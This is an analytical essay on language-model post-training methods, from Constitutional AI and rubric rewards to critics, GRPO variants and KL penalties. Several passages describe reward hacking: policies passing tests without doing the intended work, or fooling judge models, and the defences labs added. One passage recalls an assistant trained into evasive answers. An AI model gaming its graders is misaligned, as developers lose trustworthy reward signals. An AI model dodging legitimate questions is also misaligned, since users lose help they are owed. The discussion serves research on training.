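1. Supervised training. A model trained only to be helpful answers prompts that people wrote to draw out harmful responses. The model then criticises its own answer in the light of one principle and rewrites it, and does the same again with other principles. The team trains a pretrained model on the final versions.
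2. Reinforcement learning. The resulting model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a judge model gets a multiple-choice question about which answer better fits a principle. The team mixes these choices with human labels for helpfulness and trains a single reward model on both.

People still did a lot of the work. Anthropic's researchers wrote the principles in what they called "a fairly ad hoc and iterative way". Crowdworkers wrote many of the harmful prompts, labelled answers for helpfulness and compared the finished models. The researchers said their long-term goal was to make human supervision "as efficacious as possible", and they left out all human harmlessness labels only to show that the technique worked.

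"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" also tested whether a language model could judge answers. On 438 pairs of answers, about half of them deliberately difficult, models chose the better answer more often when they reasoned step by step first. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was nearly as accurate as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and the trend suggested that larger models would match them.

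In the final comparison, crowdworkers found the new assistant less harmful than the earlier ones at a given level of helpfulness. That result somewhat overstates the AI judge's benefit. Anthropic's previous assistant had learned to dodge difficult questions because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. For the new comparison, the team told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which put a model trained on the old labels at a disadvantage. Some of the improvement may have come from people stating more clearly what they wanted.

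Written principles do make training goals easier to revise. A lab that relied on human labels would have to collect new ones to correct the evasiveness, but Anthropic could edit a principle and have the model relabel everything.

### Sending only the hard cases to people

A judge model can produce preference labels without special training. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), the researchers show a language model a text with two candidate summaries and prompt it to assess their quality. They add this assessment to a second prompt, which asks for the preferred summary, "1" or "2", and read off the probability of each answer. If the model gives "1" a 60% chance and "2" a 20% chance, with the rest on other tokens, the label is 75% to 25%, which records a degree of uncertainty that a single human choice does not.

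*RLTHF* (2025) tests a way to choose which pairs people should check. An AI first labels all the pairs. A reward model trained on those labels then helps find the ones that are probably wrong, and people correct them. The researchers tried this on a dialogue dataset, with human labels for 6% of the pairs, and on Reddit summaries, with 7%. They then trained policies with DPO on the resulting data.

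These policies had a higher win rate than policies trained on AI labels alone or on a mixture with the same number of human labels placed at random. This is close to the test needed to assess the view, because the comparison involves a specific job (correcting particular mistakes) and shows what happens when people stop doing it or do it in the wrong places.

The policies even beat those trained entirely on human labels, which is odd because the human corrections came from the same dataset. The researchers credit how they filtered the reward model's training data, so the result isn't evidence that the AI judged better than the people did.

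The saving is large in any case. At $5 to $20 per judgement, human labels for 100,000 pairs would cost $500,000 to $2 million. Human labels for only 6% of them would cost $30,000 to $120,000, and AI labels for the rest would add less than $1,000.

### What people write now

By 2026, much of the human work had moved from comparing answers to writing the material that defines a good answer. In the Interconnects discussion, Lambert guesses that labs still use some human preference data but that synthetic data has a much bigger role. He adds that they no longer use many human-written demonstrations.

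*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes how NVIDIA expanded 565 expert-written financial reasoning questions into 366,243 question-and-answer pairs for supervised training, or about 650 for every expert question. NVIDIA applied the questions to other companies and years, and had language models rephrase them, write candidate answers and choose the best ones.

Experts also write tasks for reinforcement learning. Mehta and Chen (2026) tested five datasets of such tasks in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*. Their employer, Surge AI, sells the datasets. Each task comes with hidden tests, a reference answer or a rubric. A program runs the tests, and a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, grades everything else. Unlike a preference label, which covers one pair of answers, a rubric can grade any number of rollouts.

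Training on each dataset separately raised the scores on twelve benchmarks by 4.5 to 13.8 points. On SWE-bench Pro V2, a software engineering test from another group, the score rose from 86.9% to 92.1%. The largest gain, from 10.4% to 24.2%, was on one of Surge AI's own benchmarks, GDP.pdf, a set of questions about documents. Mehta and Chen compared each trained model only with its starting point, not with one trained on similar tasks written by a model. The results therefore show that training on the data helps, but not that experts had to write it.

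One of their side results is more informative. The rubrics for office tasks list what the agent must not change as well as what it should do, and breaking a prohibition cuts the reward to zero or below. After training with these rubrics, the share of tasks in which the agent broke at least one rule fell from 37.3% to 32.5% on AutomationBench, another group's test of office work. A version trained on questions about documents also completed more of these tasks than before, but the share in which it broke a rule rose from 34.7% to 40.0%. The two datasets differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that the drop came from the written prohibitions rather than from a general improvement in skill.

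Rubrics contain mistakes as well. AI agents audited GDP.pdf and judged 49 criteria to be broken. Their audit also led to another 27 being regraded with clearer instructions. These corrections raised the measured gain from 13.8 to 18.6 points. Models have therefore begun to check human-written rubrics as well as apply them.

### Why checking programs were not enough

RLVR seemed to remove the reward model altogether, because a program compares the policy's final answer with a stored one or runs a set of tests. The reward model supplied the standard for a good answer and applied it to each rollout. Under RLVR, whoever writes the stored answer or the tests supplies the standard, and the program applies it.

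Checking answers with a program works only when someone can write the answer or the tests in advance. No simple program can judge whether advice is tactful or a refusal is reasonable. In the last stage of training R1, DeepSeek therefore used programs to check the reasoning tasks and reward models to score responses to general requests for helpfulness and harmlessness.

A policy can also earn reward from a program without doing what the developers wanted. For example, a set of tests rewards any code that passes, however it does so. For GLM-5.2, Z.ai added a model judge to guard against cheating.

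Rubrics combine features of both approaches. They break a broad question, such as whether a response is good, into narrow ones that a judge model can answer with yes or no. For two of the Surge AI datasets, the reward is

reward = (c + 0.5 × a) / 1.5

where c is the share of criteria that the response meets, and a is 1 if it meets all of them and 0 otherwise. With ten criteria, a response that meets nine gets 0.60 and one that meets all ten gets 1. The last criterion is therefore worth 0.40, while each of the others adds only about 0.07. Mehta and Chen report that most of the difference in reward between rollouts in a group came from this bonus on the dataset of complex instructions.

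A policy may also learn to fool the judge, so the judge needs some protection. In these experiments, it saw only the final answer or the final state of the simulated company's systems, not the policy's reasoning. For the complex instructions, its prompt included a warning that a response's claim to have met a criterion is not evidence. On questions about charts, a response that offered two alternative values scored zero.

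Generative reward models are another attempt to make the judge harder to exploit. NVIDIA chose them for its Nemotron 3 models because, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano*, several earlier studies had found that they work better on unfamiliar responses than Bradley-Terry reward models do, which reduces the risk of reward hacking. Some also take written instructions. A model card from NVIDIA (2025) describes a judge that scores a response against a principle the user supplies, much as Anthropic's judge did in 2022. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, NVIDIA's judge scored 95.5 on safety but only 80.4 on chat and 77.0 on code, so even a strong judge makes a fair number of mistakes that a policy can exploit.

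### Nemotron 3 Super's preference stage

NVIDIA used a judge of this kind in a separate, final RLHF stage for Nemotron 3 Super. The stage followed reinforcement learning in 21 environments, from mathematics to safety, and a stage on software engineering. It was meant to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with people. NVIDIA's documentation page *RLHF (Stage 3)* lists the judge's comparisons as the main reward, alongside a check on the use of tools.

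Human preferences still influence the model indirectly, through the judge. NVIDIA trained the judge on HelpSteer 3, a public set of human comparisons, on part of a collection of votes from the chatbot comparison site LMArena, and on preferences it had gathered more recently. It used written principles to guide the judge on safety and on how the model should describe its identity.

This judge is far larger than InstructGPT's reward model, which was a small fraction of its policy's size. NVIDIA built its judge from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, almost twice the size of the 120-billion-parameter policy. At 2 bytes per parameter, the judge's weights alone take up 470 GB.

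Comparing responses in pairs also takes many calls to the judge. With 16 responses to a prompt, there are 120 possible pairs. For the smaller Nano model, NVIDIA's *Stage 2* describes a circular scheme that needs only 16 comparisons per prompt. For a batch of 128 prompts, this reduces the total from 15,360 comparisons to 2,048.

Timbers recalled large gains from the preference stage, but the evaluation in *Nemotron 3 Super* doesn't measure them. It compares the finished model with two competitors, not with a version trained without that stage. On Arena-Hard-V2, a chat benchmark, the model scored 73.9, slightly below Qwen3.5's 75.2 and well below GPT-OSS's 90.3. NVIDIA had also used the judge throughout the first stage, so even a run without the preference stage would not show what happens when the judge is missing.

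NVIDIA does give before-and-after figures for a different kind of preference training. After a DPO step on Nano, the rate at which the model invented tool calls fell from 8.33% to 0.7%, and its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 80.9% to 84.6%. Preference data can evidently fix a specific fault in a model with little harm to its other abilities, but Nano is a smaller model, and DPO needs no judge during training.

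The *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra Technical Report* lists the generative reward model that judged responses during RLHF among the released checkpoints, so other researchers could try the recipe with and without it.

### A value function inside the policy

For the critic, the view needs a substitute that can follow the expected reward from token to token, because a group average gives only one estimate for the whole response. Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, derive one from the policy's own probabilities. They extend the algebra behind DPO from whole responses to single tokens. For a policy that has reached the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence, and with no discount on later rewards, they show that

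β log [π(token) / π_ref(token)] − β KL = r + V(next) − V(now)

Here KL is the divergence between the policy's and the reference model's predictions at that point. The right-hand side is the change in expected reward that a critic would normally estimate. The left-hand side can be computed without a critic, and measures how much more likely this token is under the policy than under the reference model, compared with the average over all the tokens the policy might have chosen.

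Summing this quantity over a whole response cancels the values in the middle and leaves the final reward minus the expected reward at the start. VIMPO estimates that expected reward with a group average. If two of eight rollouts succeed, the average is 0.25, and VIMPO trains the policy so that the left-hand side sums to +0.75 over each successful rollout and −0.25 over each failed one. A second loss, similar to PPO's, uses the amount for each token as that token's advantage.

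The equation is exact only for the ideal policy. At the start of training, every log-ratio is zero, so the implied value is the group average at every token. The implied value may stay inaccurate for a long time. The team set β to 0.0005, so the log-ratios in a successful rollout would have to exceed the KL terms by a total of 1,500 to reach the target of 0.75.

VIMPO still did better than GRPO. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 54,400 mathematics problems, and VIMPO averaged 39.5% over four benchmarks and GRPO 37.4%. In another test, they flipped a quarter of the rewards, so that some correct answers counted as wrong and some wrong answers counted as correct. After 200 steps, VIMPO averaged 35.9% and GRPO 32.2%.

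These figures come from a single run per method. The team tuned the two settings specific to VIMPO but did not tune the shared settings separately for each method. They also did not compare VIMPO with a well-tuned critic, so it is unclear whether the policy's probabilities work as well as a critic.

In a partial removal test, the policy learned more slowly without the PPO-style loss, but removing that loss took away a whole source of updates as well as the token-level advantages. A better test would keep the loss and give every token in a rollout the same average advantage. If the score hardly changed, the implied value function would be contributing little to it.

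VIMPO also brings back the frozen reference model, which many GRPO recipes do without. This still uses far less memory than training a critic. But at every token, the method has to compare the trained model's probabilities with the reference model's across the entire vocabulary, which the team says could require a lot of compute with larger models and longer responses.

In *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary critic-free training already carries a signal like a critic's. They look at the backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change. A model's attention layers let each token draw on earlier ones, so the backward pass sends information from later tokens to the model's internal states at earlier ones.

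They compare this information with the gradient of the value function, which describes how the expected reward would change if an internal state changed slightly. In a simplified model where tokens vary smoothly, they prove that the two are equal on average. A real language model has to pick one separate token at a time, which breaks part of the path. The team's bound on the resulting error at each step is proportional to

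√(H / log |V|)

where H is the entropy of the policy, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, and |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. When the policy is almost sure of its next token, little information is lost.

The theory also predicts that models with a strong signal of this kind and plenty of room to improve should gain most from reinforcement learning. The team tested this on 20 pretraining checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. The task was to copy a label (A, B, C or D) from the prompt, and the reward was the probability the model assigned to the correct label. The rank correlation between predicted and actual gains was about 0.60, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.

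That evidence supports the prediction reasonably well, but it only weakly supports the idea that the signal replaces a critic, because the answer is a single token and there is no long chain of steps to divide the credit among. The researchers describe the set-up as partly toy-like.

A more basic problem is that PPO with a critic uses the same backward pass. The signal from later tokens to earlier ones already existed, so it can't have taken over the critic's work when labs removed the critic. (The paper groups PPO with critic-free methods, although PPO normally trains a critic.) The hypothesis may help explain why labs could drop the critic without much harm. Researchers could test this by blocking that signal and checking whether doing so harms critic-free training more than training with a critic.

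### When nobody takes over the job

The KL penalty in Nemotron 3 Super is the best example in support of this view. NVIDIA set the penalty to zero in the first two stages of reinforcement learning and to 0.0001 in the preference stage. InstructGPT's coefficient was 200 times larger, but the rewards were on different scales. NVIDIA considers the penalty critical for keeping the skills the model learned earlier.

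Something else must have protected those skills while the penalty was off, most likely the mixture of tasks. In the first stage, each update reflected all 21 environments, so a change that damaged the model's mathematics would have lowered its reward. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports that training on one environment at a time led to severe regressions on other benchmarks, as this explanation predicts. In the preference stage, where almost all the reward came from one judge, NVIDIA restored the penalty. A run of the preference stage with the penalty still at zero would complete the test of this explanation, but nobody has published one.

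The supervised stage is a similar but less thoroughly tested example. Mehta and Chen stress that their training had no supervised stage, but they started from a model that NVIDIA had already post-trained. That earlier training had presumably taught the model to answer in a usable form. Repeating their training on a model that had only been pretrained would show how much their results depended on NVIDIA's post-training.

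R1-Zero is harder to reconcile with this view, because no other part of the recipe made the output readable after the supervised stage was removed. The same is true of DPO on programming problems, where nothing replaced on-policy sampling.

The view that the work moved elsewhere is useful only if its defenders specify in advance how well the substitute should perform. Otherwise the view can't be proved wrong, because they can attribute any failure to a poor substitute. They could say, for instance, that pretraining took over the supervised stage's job in R1-Zero and did it badly. One possible standard is that readers should find the substitute's output as clear as before, and R1-Zero fails it. GRPO's group average met a reasonable standard on short answers, but not on the agent runs that Z.ai had to split into pieces. A useful version of the view also implies that restoring the old part alongside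 the substitute should add little.

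## The view that fashion, weak baselines and organisation drive the cycle

A more sceptical explanation than those so far is that labs often keep or drop a component for reasons that have little to do with whether it works. On this view, researchers copy the recipe that is currently admired, test new methods against badly tuned old ones, and pick methods that suit their staff and hardware. A component can therefore be dropped or brought back without anyone showing whether it helps.

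(A "weak baseline" in this sense is a poorly tuned comparison method. It has nothing to do with the baseline that training subtracts from the reward.)

### Fashion, according to two recipe builders

Lambert and Timbers built post-training recipes together at Ai2. In their June 2026 Interconnects discussion, Timbers said that some changes follow "what's in fashion" more than rigorous ablations, which are experiments that remove one part at a time. His example was Nemotron 3 Super's RLHF stage, which was unfashionable but, as he recalled, very effective. However, NVIDIA published no run without that stage, so his example also lacks a supporting ablation.

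Lambert's remarks on DPO support this view because they concern its status rather than its performance. He expects people who still use DPO to be "looked down upon", although he thinks it remains an efficient choice for a team starting to develop a training recipe. He also thinks it would work on answers checked by a program, but finds the idea "intellectually less appealing".

Lambert also has a technical explanation for DPO's decline, though he offers it only as a hypothesis. Ai2 trained Olmo 3's supervised stage largely on text from other developers' models, mainly Qwen and DeepSeek. That text is quite unlike what Ai2's base model would write, so the supervised stage leaves flaws that DPO corrects. Larger labs increasingly make their supervised data with their own models, which leaves DPO less to correct. This would be easy to test, because DPO should improve a model more after supervised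 training on another developer's outputs than after training on the lab's own. If the improvement is the same in both cases, fashion becomes a more likely reason for dropping DPO.

### How the organisation shapes the recipe

Lambert's main claim is about staffing. He said running a complicated recipe means "wrangling an org chart", which papers never state very explicitly. The Tülu 3 team could not grow the way Meta's Llama 3 team had, and he considers this a big reason it settled on three clear stages. In his earlier Interconnects talk, he estimated that Tülu 3 cost over $1 million, a small fraction of his estimate for Llama 3.1.

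Ai2 kept its recipe once it had one that fitted its staff. OLMo 2 followed Tülu 3 by about a month, and Lambert says only "We just applied the recipe" to explain how the team got from one to the other. After DeepSeek released R1, Ai2 added reasoning to its existing three stages for Olmo 3 instead of rebuilding R1's recipe. This was easier, but Lambert thinks it had a lower ceiling. He says the recipe was stuck because the organisation had not changed. But he also doubts that R1's approach would have helped models as small as Olmo 3, which is a technical reason for the same decision.

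Large labs need to give many people useful work. Multi-teacher distillation suits them because separate teams can build the specialist teachers at the same time, and Lambert and Timbers list this among the reasons it spread. But dividing the work this way can also create training problems. NVIDIA developed its teachers and its student in parallel, on different supervised data, and the student's responses turned out to be unfamiliar to some of the teachers. This made those teachers' feedback less reliable, which NVIDIA then had to fix.

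Labs can also divide the work without training specialist models. For agent training, *GLM-5* describes a system in which each kind of task runs as a separate service, with its own code for producing rollouts and calculating rewards. A central program decides how many rollouts each service contributes. A team can add a task without changing the training code, which lets many teams contribute to a single training run. A small staff may rule out the most elaborate recipes, but a lab with a large staff can evidently choose between training specialists and combining its teams' work in one run.

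### Two opposite temperature schedules

Timbers also said that Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 both change the sampling temperature during training but "claim the exact opposite thing" about the direction. This would support the sceptical view, because if two labs can follow contradictory advice and both produce strong models, the advice may be little more than habit.

Temperature controls how random the policy's choices are. At temperature T, the sampler raises each token's probability p to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1:

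new probability ∝ p^(1/T)

Suppose the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20%. At a temperature of 2, the sampler picks them 67% and 33% of the time, and at 0.5 it picks them 94% and 6% of the time. A high temperature produces more varied rollouts, some of them bad.

The reports on the models Timbers named don't support him. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) mentions no temperature schedule in its account of reinforcement learning, and *GLM-5* gives temperatures only for its evaluations. But the reports on the previous generation do disagree. For creative writing and complex reasoning, the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) recommends starting at a high temperature so that the policy discovers good strategies, then lowering it because randomness late in training makes the output unreliable. When Z.ai trained GLM-4.5 in the same year, it raised the temperature whenever the average reward levelled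 off.

The two rules conflict less than they seem to, because variety depends on both the temperature and how certain the policy is, and the policy grows more certain as it trains. If the 80/20 split above becomes 95/5, the sampler needs a temperature of about 2.1 to get back to 80/20. Z.ai raised the temperature to make up for this loss of variety. To limit the loss in performance, it periodically tested a range of temperatures on held-out problems and chose the highest one that lowered performance by no more than 1%. The labs still disagree about whether a policy should keep exploring late in training, and the answer could easily depend on the tasks.

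Neither lab published a comparison with a constant temperature. Z.ai did publish one for another disputed setting in the same recipe, the response length limit, and there the earlier advice failed for an identifiable technical reason. Earlier research had advised training with short responses first and gradually raising the limit. Z.ai found that this did lasting damage to a model that had already learned to write 64,000-token responses in its supervised stage, and that training at the full length from the start worked better.

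Another difficulty is that a lab's reports can stop mentioning a component without explanation, as Moonshot AI's did. For Kimi K2, the company added three things to its reinforcement learning: a token budget for each response, a temperature schedule, and an extra loss on hand-picked text to prevent forgetting (much like InstructGPT's use of pretraining text). *Kimi K2.5* reports that models trained under a rigid token budget had trouble using more tokens when they were allowed to, so Moonshot began to alternate between limited and unlimited phases. The report's account of reinforcement learning doesn't mention the other two additions. Moonshot may have tested and dropped them, dropped them without a test, or kept them without saying so, and an outsider counting removals could easily mistake any of these for fashion.

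### Why a new method tends to win its first comparison

A researcher who proposes a method normally spends weeks tuning it, then runs the older method with standard settings. Chance alone then favours the new method. Suppose the two methods are equally good and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. The researcher tries ten equally good settings of the new method, reports the best score, and runs the old method once. The best of ten draws is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the new method appears to win by about 3 points. Tuning both methods equally would remove this advantage but require nearly twice as many runs.

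Before language models made reinforcement learning popular, researchers in the field had already measured how large such effects can be. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated running robot ten times with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO. The runs differed only in the random seed, the number that determines every random choice in a run. The team split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two resulting learning curves differed so much that a standard statistical test gave p = 0.0016, which many readers would take as proof that one algorithm was better.

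Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and many of those splits would show a smaller difference between the groups. But a researcher with five runs per method sees only one split, and many papers at the time reported five runs or fewer. Henderson and colleagues also ran several public implementations of the same algorithm and found large differences between them.

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) examined why PPO beat TRPO. In principle, the difference is how they limit each update. TRPO restricts the KL divergence between the old and new policies, while PPO clips the ratio of their probabilities. But the standard PPO code also contained nine other details, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate over time. The team therefore ran each algorithm with and without these details on three simulated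 robots.

| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extras (the usual version) | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO without them (the usual version) | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

The usual comparison is between PPO with extra implementation details in its code and TRPO without them. In that comparison, PPO leads by 501 points on Walker2d. The lead falls to 242 when both algorithms have these details, and PPO is slightly behind when neither does. On Humanoid, TRPO with the details comfortably beats PPO. Most of the improvement that researchers had credited to PPO's central idea came from these details.

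These were small networks trained from scratch, and a pretrained language model usually gives steadier results, but the lesson about code still applies. GLM-5 uses a form of attention that selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens at each step. The fast versions of this selection could give different results for the same input, and performance with them dropped drastically after only a few steps of reinforcement learning. Z.ai fixed the problem with a slightly slower version that always gives the same result. A lab that met this fault while testing a new algorithm might well have blamed the algorithm.

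The earlier language-model experiments can mislead in similar ways. In the programming tests of 2024, PPO finished far below or well above iterative DPO depending on three settings. GRPO collapsed early in training until Hou and colleagues added their token filter, after which it trained steadily. Poor tuning can therefore make a component look useless when someone wants to remove it, and later make its replacement look hopeless when someone wants to bring the component back. That would produce a cycle of removals and returns even if the tasks never changed.

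*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) is one of two studies from 2025 that reran or rescored recent methods under common conditions. It found that on small mathematics benchmarks, a single model's score had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points across seeds. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Under a standard evaluation, most of the reinforcement learning methods it tested improved scores only modestly, by much less than originally claimed.

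*Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reran popular modifications of GRPO in one software framework. The original papers disagree, much as the temperature rules do. Some divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group, some by that of the whole batch, and some not at all. In the reruns, the best choice often depended on the model and data. For instance, averaging the loss over tokens instead of over responses helped base models but did little for models that had already been post-trained. A plain PPO loss with no critic and only two of the modifications beat both GRPO and the more elaborate DAPO. The team was proposing that combination itself, so this result deserves some of the same suspicion.

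### Publishing, hardware and software

A simple method also has advantages that don't depend on its scores. A paper can explain it in a few lines, other groups can reproduce it, and it needs less hardware. Many university groups can therefore study variants of GRPO but not large critics, so published evidence will tend to concentrate on methods that most researchers have the hardware to run.

Lambert says in the same discussion that researchers with more compute are much more likely to succeed, which he calls "a horrible equilibrium for the world". Attention also follows the largest labs. Timbers thinks Olmo 3's synthetic preference pairs could be more robust than the usual ones, and he suspects that researchers cite this approach less because the largest labs don't need it. Neither offers figures, and it is hard to say how much these factors influence a company that can afford either method.

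Existing software also affects which components labs bring back. Timbers says that a team with a working reinforcement learning system needs only a few tweaks to add on-policy distillation. Adding a critic takes more work because it is a second model to train. This could explain why distillation spread within months while critics stayed rare, even if both were equally useful.

But engineers can change software if they have a good enough reason. Familiar tools better explain why a lab leaves a recipe alone than why it restores a difficult component.

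### Z.ai's critic went against the fashion

This view is hard to apply to GLM-5.2, because group averages were the fashionable choice in early 2026. Moonshot used them for Kimi K2.5, as did DeepSeek, NVIDIA and Z.ai in their own recipes, and Z.ai's software was built around them. Z.ai had to do extra engineering to return to a critic, which was unfashionable. It gave specific reasons for the change, chiefly that its agent runs had become too long to compare in groups.

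Z.ai had described trouble with groups before the switch, which is some evidence that it didn't invent its reasons afterwards. In February, *GLM-5* reported that the simulated computers used for coding tasks sometimes crashed for reasons unrelated to the model. Z.ai excluded those runs, which left some groups incomplete. If more than half of a group survived, the team filled the gaps with copies of the surviving runs. Otherwise, it discarded the whole group. With eight runs per group, four crashes would also waste the four surviving runs, whereas a method with one run per prompt would lose only the runs that crashed.

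A sceptic could answer that critics were so unusual by 2026 that restoring one was also a way to stand out. That might explain a research paper, but it is less convincing for a company that put a critic into a flagship model and kept it for the next release, since a bad choice would have had serious consequences. Fashion also explains very little if it can account for both following the crowd and leaving it, and the same is true of organisation if any training recipe can be said to reflect the staff.

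The view fits some other cases much better. Weak comparisons probably helped DPO beat PPO in early tests, and Lambert's first-hand account makes staffing a likely reason for Ai2's three stages. Both cases concern why a lab adopted or kept a simple recipe, and the view explains less about why a lab would later take on more work to restore a component.

### Evidence that could separate the causes

Differences within one lab would be especially informative, because the staff, software and intellectual climate are the same for every task. If a lab trains a critic only for long agent runs and uses group averages for short answers, the tasks are the likely reason. If it switches methods for every task at once, soon after a competitor's release, imitation is more likely. Dated records of internal experiments would also help, because ablations run before a lab chose its method are better evidence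 of a technical reason than ablations run for the paper.

The reverse comparison would keep the tasks and hardware the same while the people change. Ai2 may come close to this, now that Lambert and Timbers have both left. If its next recipe is very different for models of a similar size and purpose, the staff probably mattered, although the new team will also have read another year of research. For weak baselines, the decisive test is to rerun the comparison with the old method tuned as much as the new one. If the new method's advantage disappears, it came from unequal tuning; otherwise, it needs a technical explanation.

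## The view that most simplifications have lasted

A sceptic could accept every reversal described so far and still doubt that there is a cycle, because the published record has a selection effect. A lab that restores a critic publishes a paper about it, but a lab that keeps training models without one has nothing new to report. People who follow the papers will therefore notice the reversals and miss the removals that lasted.

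The earlier count, in which four of six components returned, is open to this objection because one restoration anywhere was enough to mark a component as returned. Suppose ten labs drop a component and each has a 10% chance of restoring it within a few years. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

With six such components, about four would return on average, even though 90% of the individual removals lasted. These numbers are invented, and real labs' choices aren't independent because labs copy each other. But four of six components could return even if labs rarely reverse a simplification.

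Selection can also hide returns, because a lab may restore a part without reporting it.

### Counting the critic by recipe and by lab

Fourteen of the sixteen recipes in the table came after Llama 2. Of those, eight had no critic, GLM-5.2 had one, and the evidence on the other five is unsettled. Lambert takes a similar view of InstructGPT's parts in general, saying in the Interconnects discussion that "almost all the canonical pieces have been moved on" in four years.

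The eight-to-one count exaggerates the support for the sceptic's view, because only four labs made those eight recipes. DeepSeek made four, NVIDIA two, and Meta and Z.ai one each. Z.ai later restored the critic, so the count by lab is three to one, and one of those three, Meta, is included for a recipe from July 2024.

DeepSeek and NVIDIA are the most useful cases because both train agents without a critic. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) credits a large collection of synthetic agent tasks with improving the model's use of tools. NVIDIA's rollouts even lagged behind the policy, a setup that Hou and colleagues consider a poor fit for group comparison.

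Not every lab therefore needs to bring the critic back for long tasks, though runs as long as Z.ai's may require it. DeepSeek and NVIDIA also get some token-by-token feedback from multi-teacher distillation, although they still have to train the teachers.

### Why training without a critic became the default

In most other uses of reinforcement learning, researchers keep the critic because learning from raw rewards is too noisy. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026), a survey, gives two reasons why language models are different. First, a lab can return to any prompt repeatedly and sample many responses at once, so it can reduce the noise by averaging. Second, a full-sized critic needs a lot of memory.

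The first reason is weakest for live conversations and long agent runs, which a lab can't easily repeat. Yang and colleagues themselves expect critics to remain useful for long reasoning. They say researchers choose between the methods by rules of thumb.

Researchers are still refining the critic-free approach. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, describe GRPO in November as widely adopted, and they work on a setting that the critic's removal created: the number of rollouts per prompt, G. For a simplified version of GRPO with a fixed total of N rollouts per update, the expected squared error of the update is

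error = [c₁ × G + c₂ + c₃ / (G − 1)] / N

c₁ measures how much the ideal update differs between prompts, while c₂ and c₃ measure the variation between responses to the same prompt. The error is lowest at G = 1 + √(c₃ / c₁). If c₃ is 49 times c₁, the best group size is 8. The part of the error that depends on G would be 3.4 times as large with groups of 2 as with groups of 8, and 2.2 times as large with groups of 32.

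The best group size changes during training, so the method re-estimates it about every 50 steps by taking an extra sample. Models trained this way did better on mathematics and code than models trained with fixed group sizes, though training took modestly longer. This change makes GRPO a little more complicated, but it still doesn't need a second trained model.

### How little can be enough

In 2025, researchers applying reinforcement learning to small models kept adding techniques. They trained in stages with different length limits, adjusted the temperature, penalised long answers and filtered out prompts the model learned nothing from. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) asked whether any of these techniques were necessary.

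The researchers ran GRPO in a single stage with fixed settings, eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty, and used a simple program to check the final answers. The only extra technique was a looser upper limit on each update, which let a token's probability rise by up to 28% instead of the usual 20%. They used the same settings for two 1.5-billion-parameter models and averaged the results over nine mathematics benchmarks.

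| Starting model | Score before | More elaborate recipe | JustRL | Training tokens, elaborate recipe | Training tokens, JustRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.7% | 53.1% (ProRL-V2) | 54.9% | 280 billion | 140 billion |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 56.7% | 63.8% (QuestA) | 64.3% | 260 billion | 110 billion |

ProRL-V2 used nine training stages, and QuestA added partial solutions to the problems as hints. JustRL's leads of 1.8 and 0.5 points are too small to show that the plain recipe is better, but they are good evidence that it works about as well.

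The saving in compute is less certain. Both elaborate recipes discard rollouts from prompts that the model always or never solves, and the JustRL paper assumes that this wastes half of the sampling. Without that waste, JustRL would use about as many tokens as ProRL-V2.

The team also added two common techniques to the first model's training. With a penalty for very long answers, the score on AIME 2024 levelled off at 50% instead of 55%. With both the penalty and a more lenient answer checker, it levelled off at 45%. In both runs the policy's choices became much less varied, so it probably stopped exploring too early.

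JustRL never tested a critic or a KL penalty, so it can't show that those parts would have been useless. It also benefited from a supervised stage, because both starting models had already learned to reason by imitating larger models. Its responses were limited to 15,000 tokens. JustRL-II, which allows much longer responses, trains a critic.

*Tricks or Traps?* tested the techniques one at a time, on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. For models fresh from pretraining, the team kept only two changes to a PPO loss with no critic. One is the way it scales the advantage:

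advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the whole batch

GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards, which exaggerates rare results. If seven of eight answers are right, the wrong one gets an advantage of −2.65, compared with −1 for a wrong answer in an evenly split group. Using the same divisor for every group reduces that ratio from 2.65 to 1.75. GRPO also gives every response equal weight, so each token in a long response counts for less. The other change gives every token equal weight instead.

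The team called this combination Lite PPO and compared it with GRPO and DAPO on six mathematics benchmarks. On the smaller model, the other two methods peaked and then collapsed, while Lite PPO kept improving. It also did better when the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on hard problems. The team reports these results as smoothed curves without a table of final scores, so the size of the lead is hard to judge.

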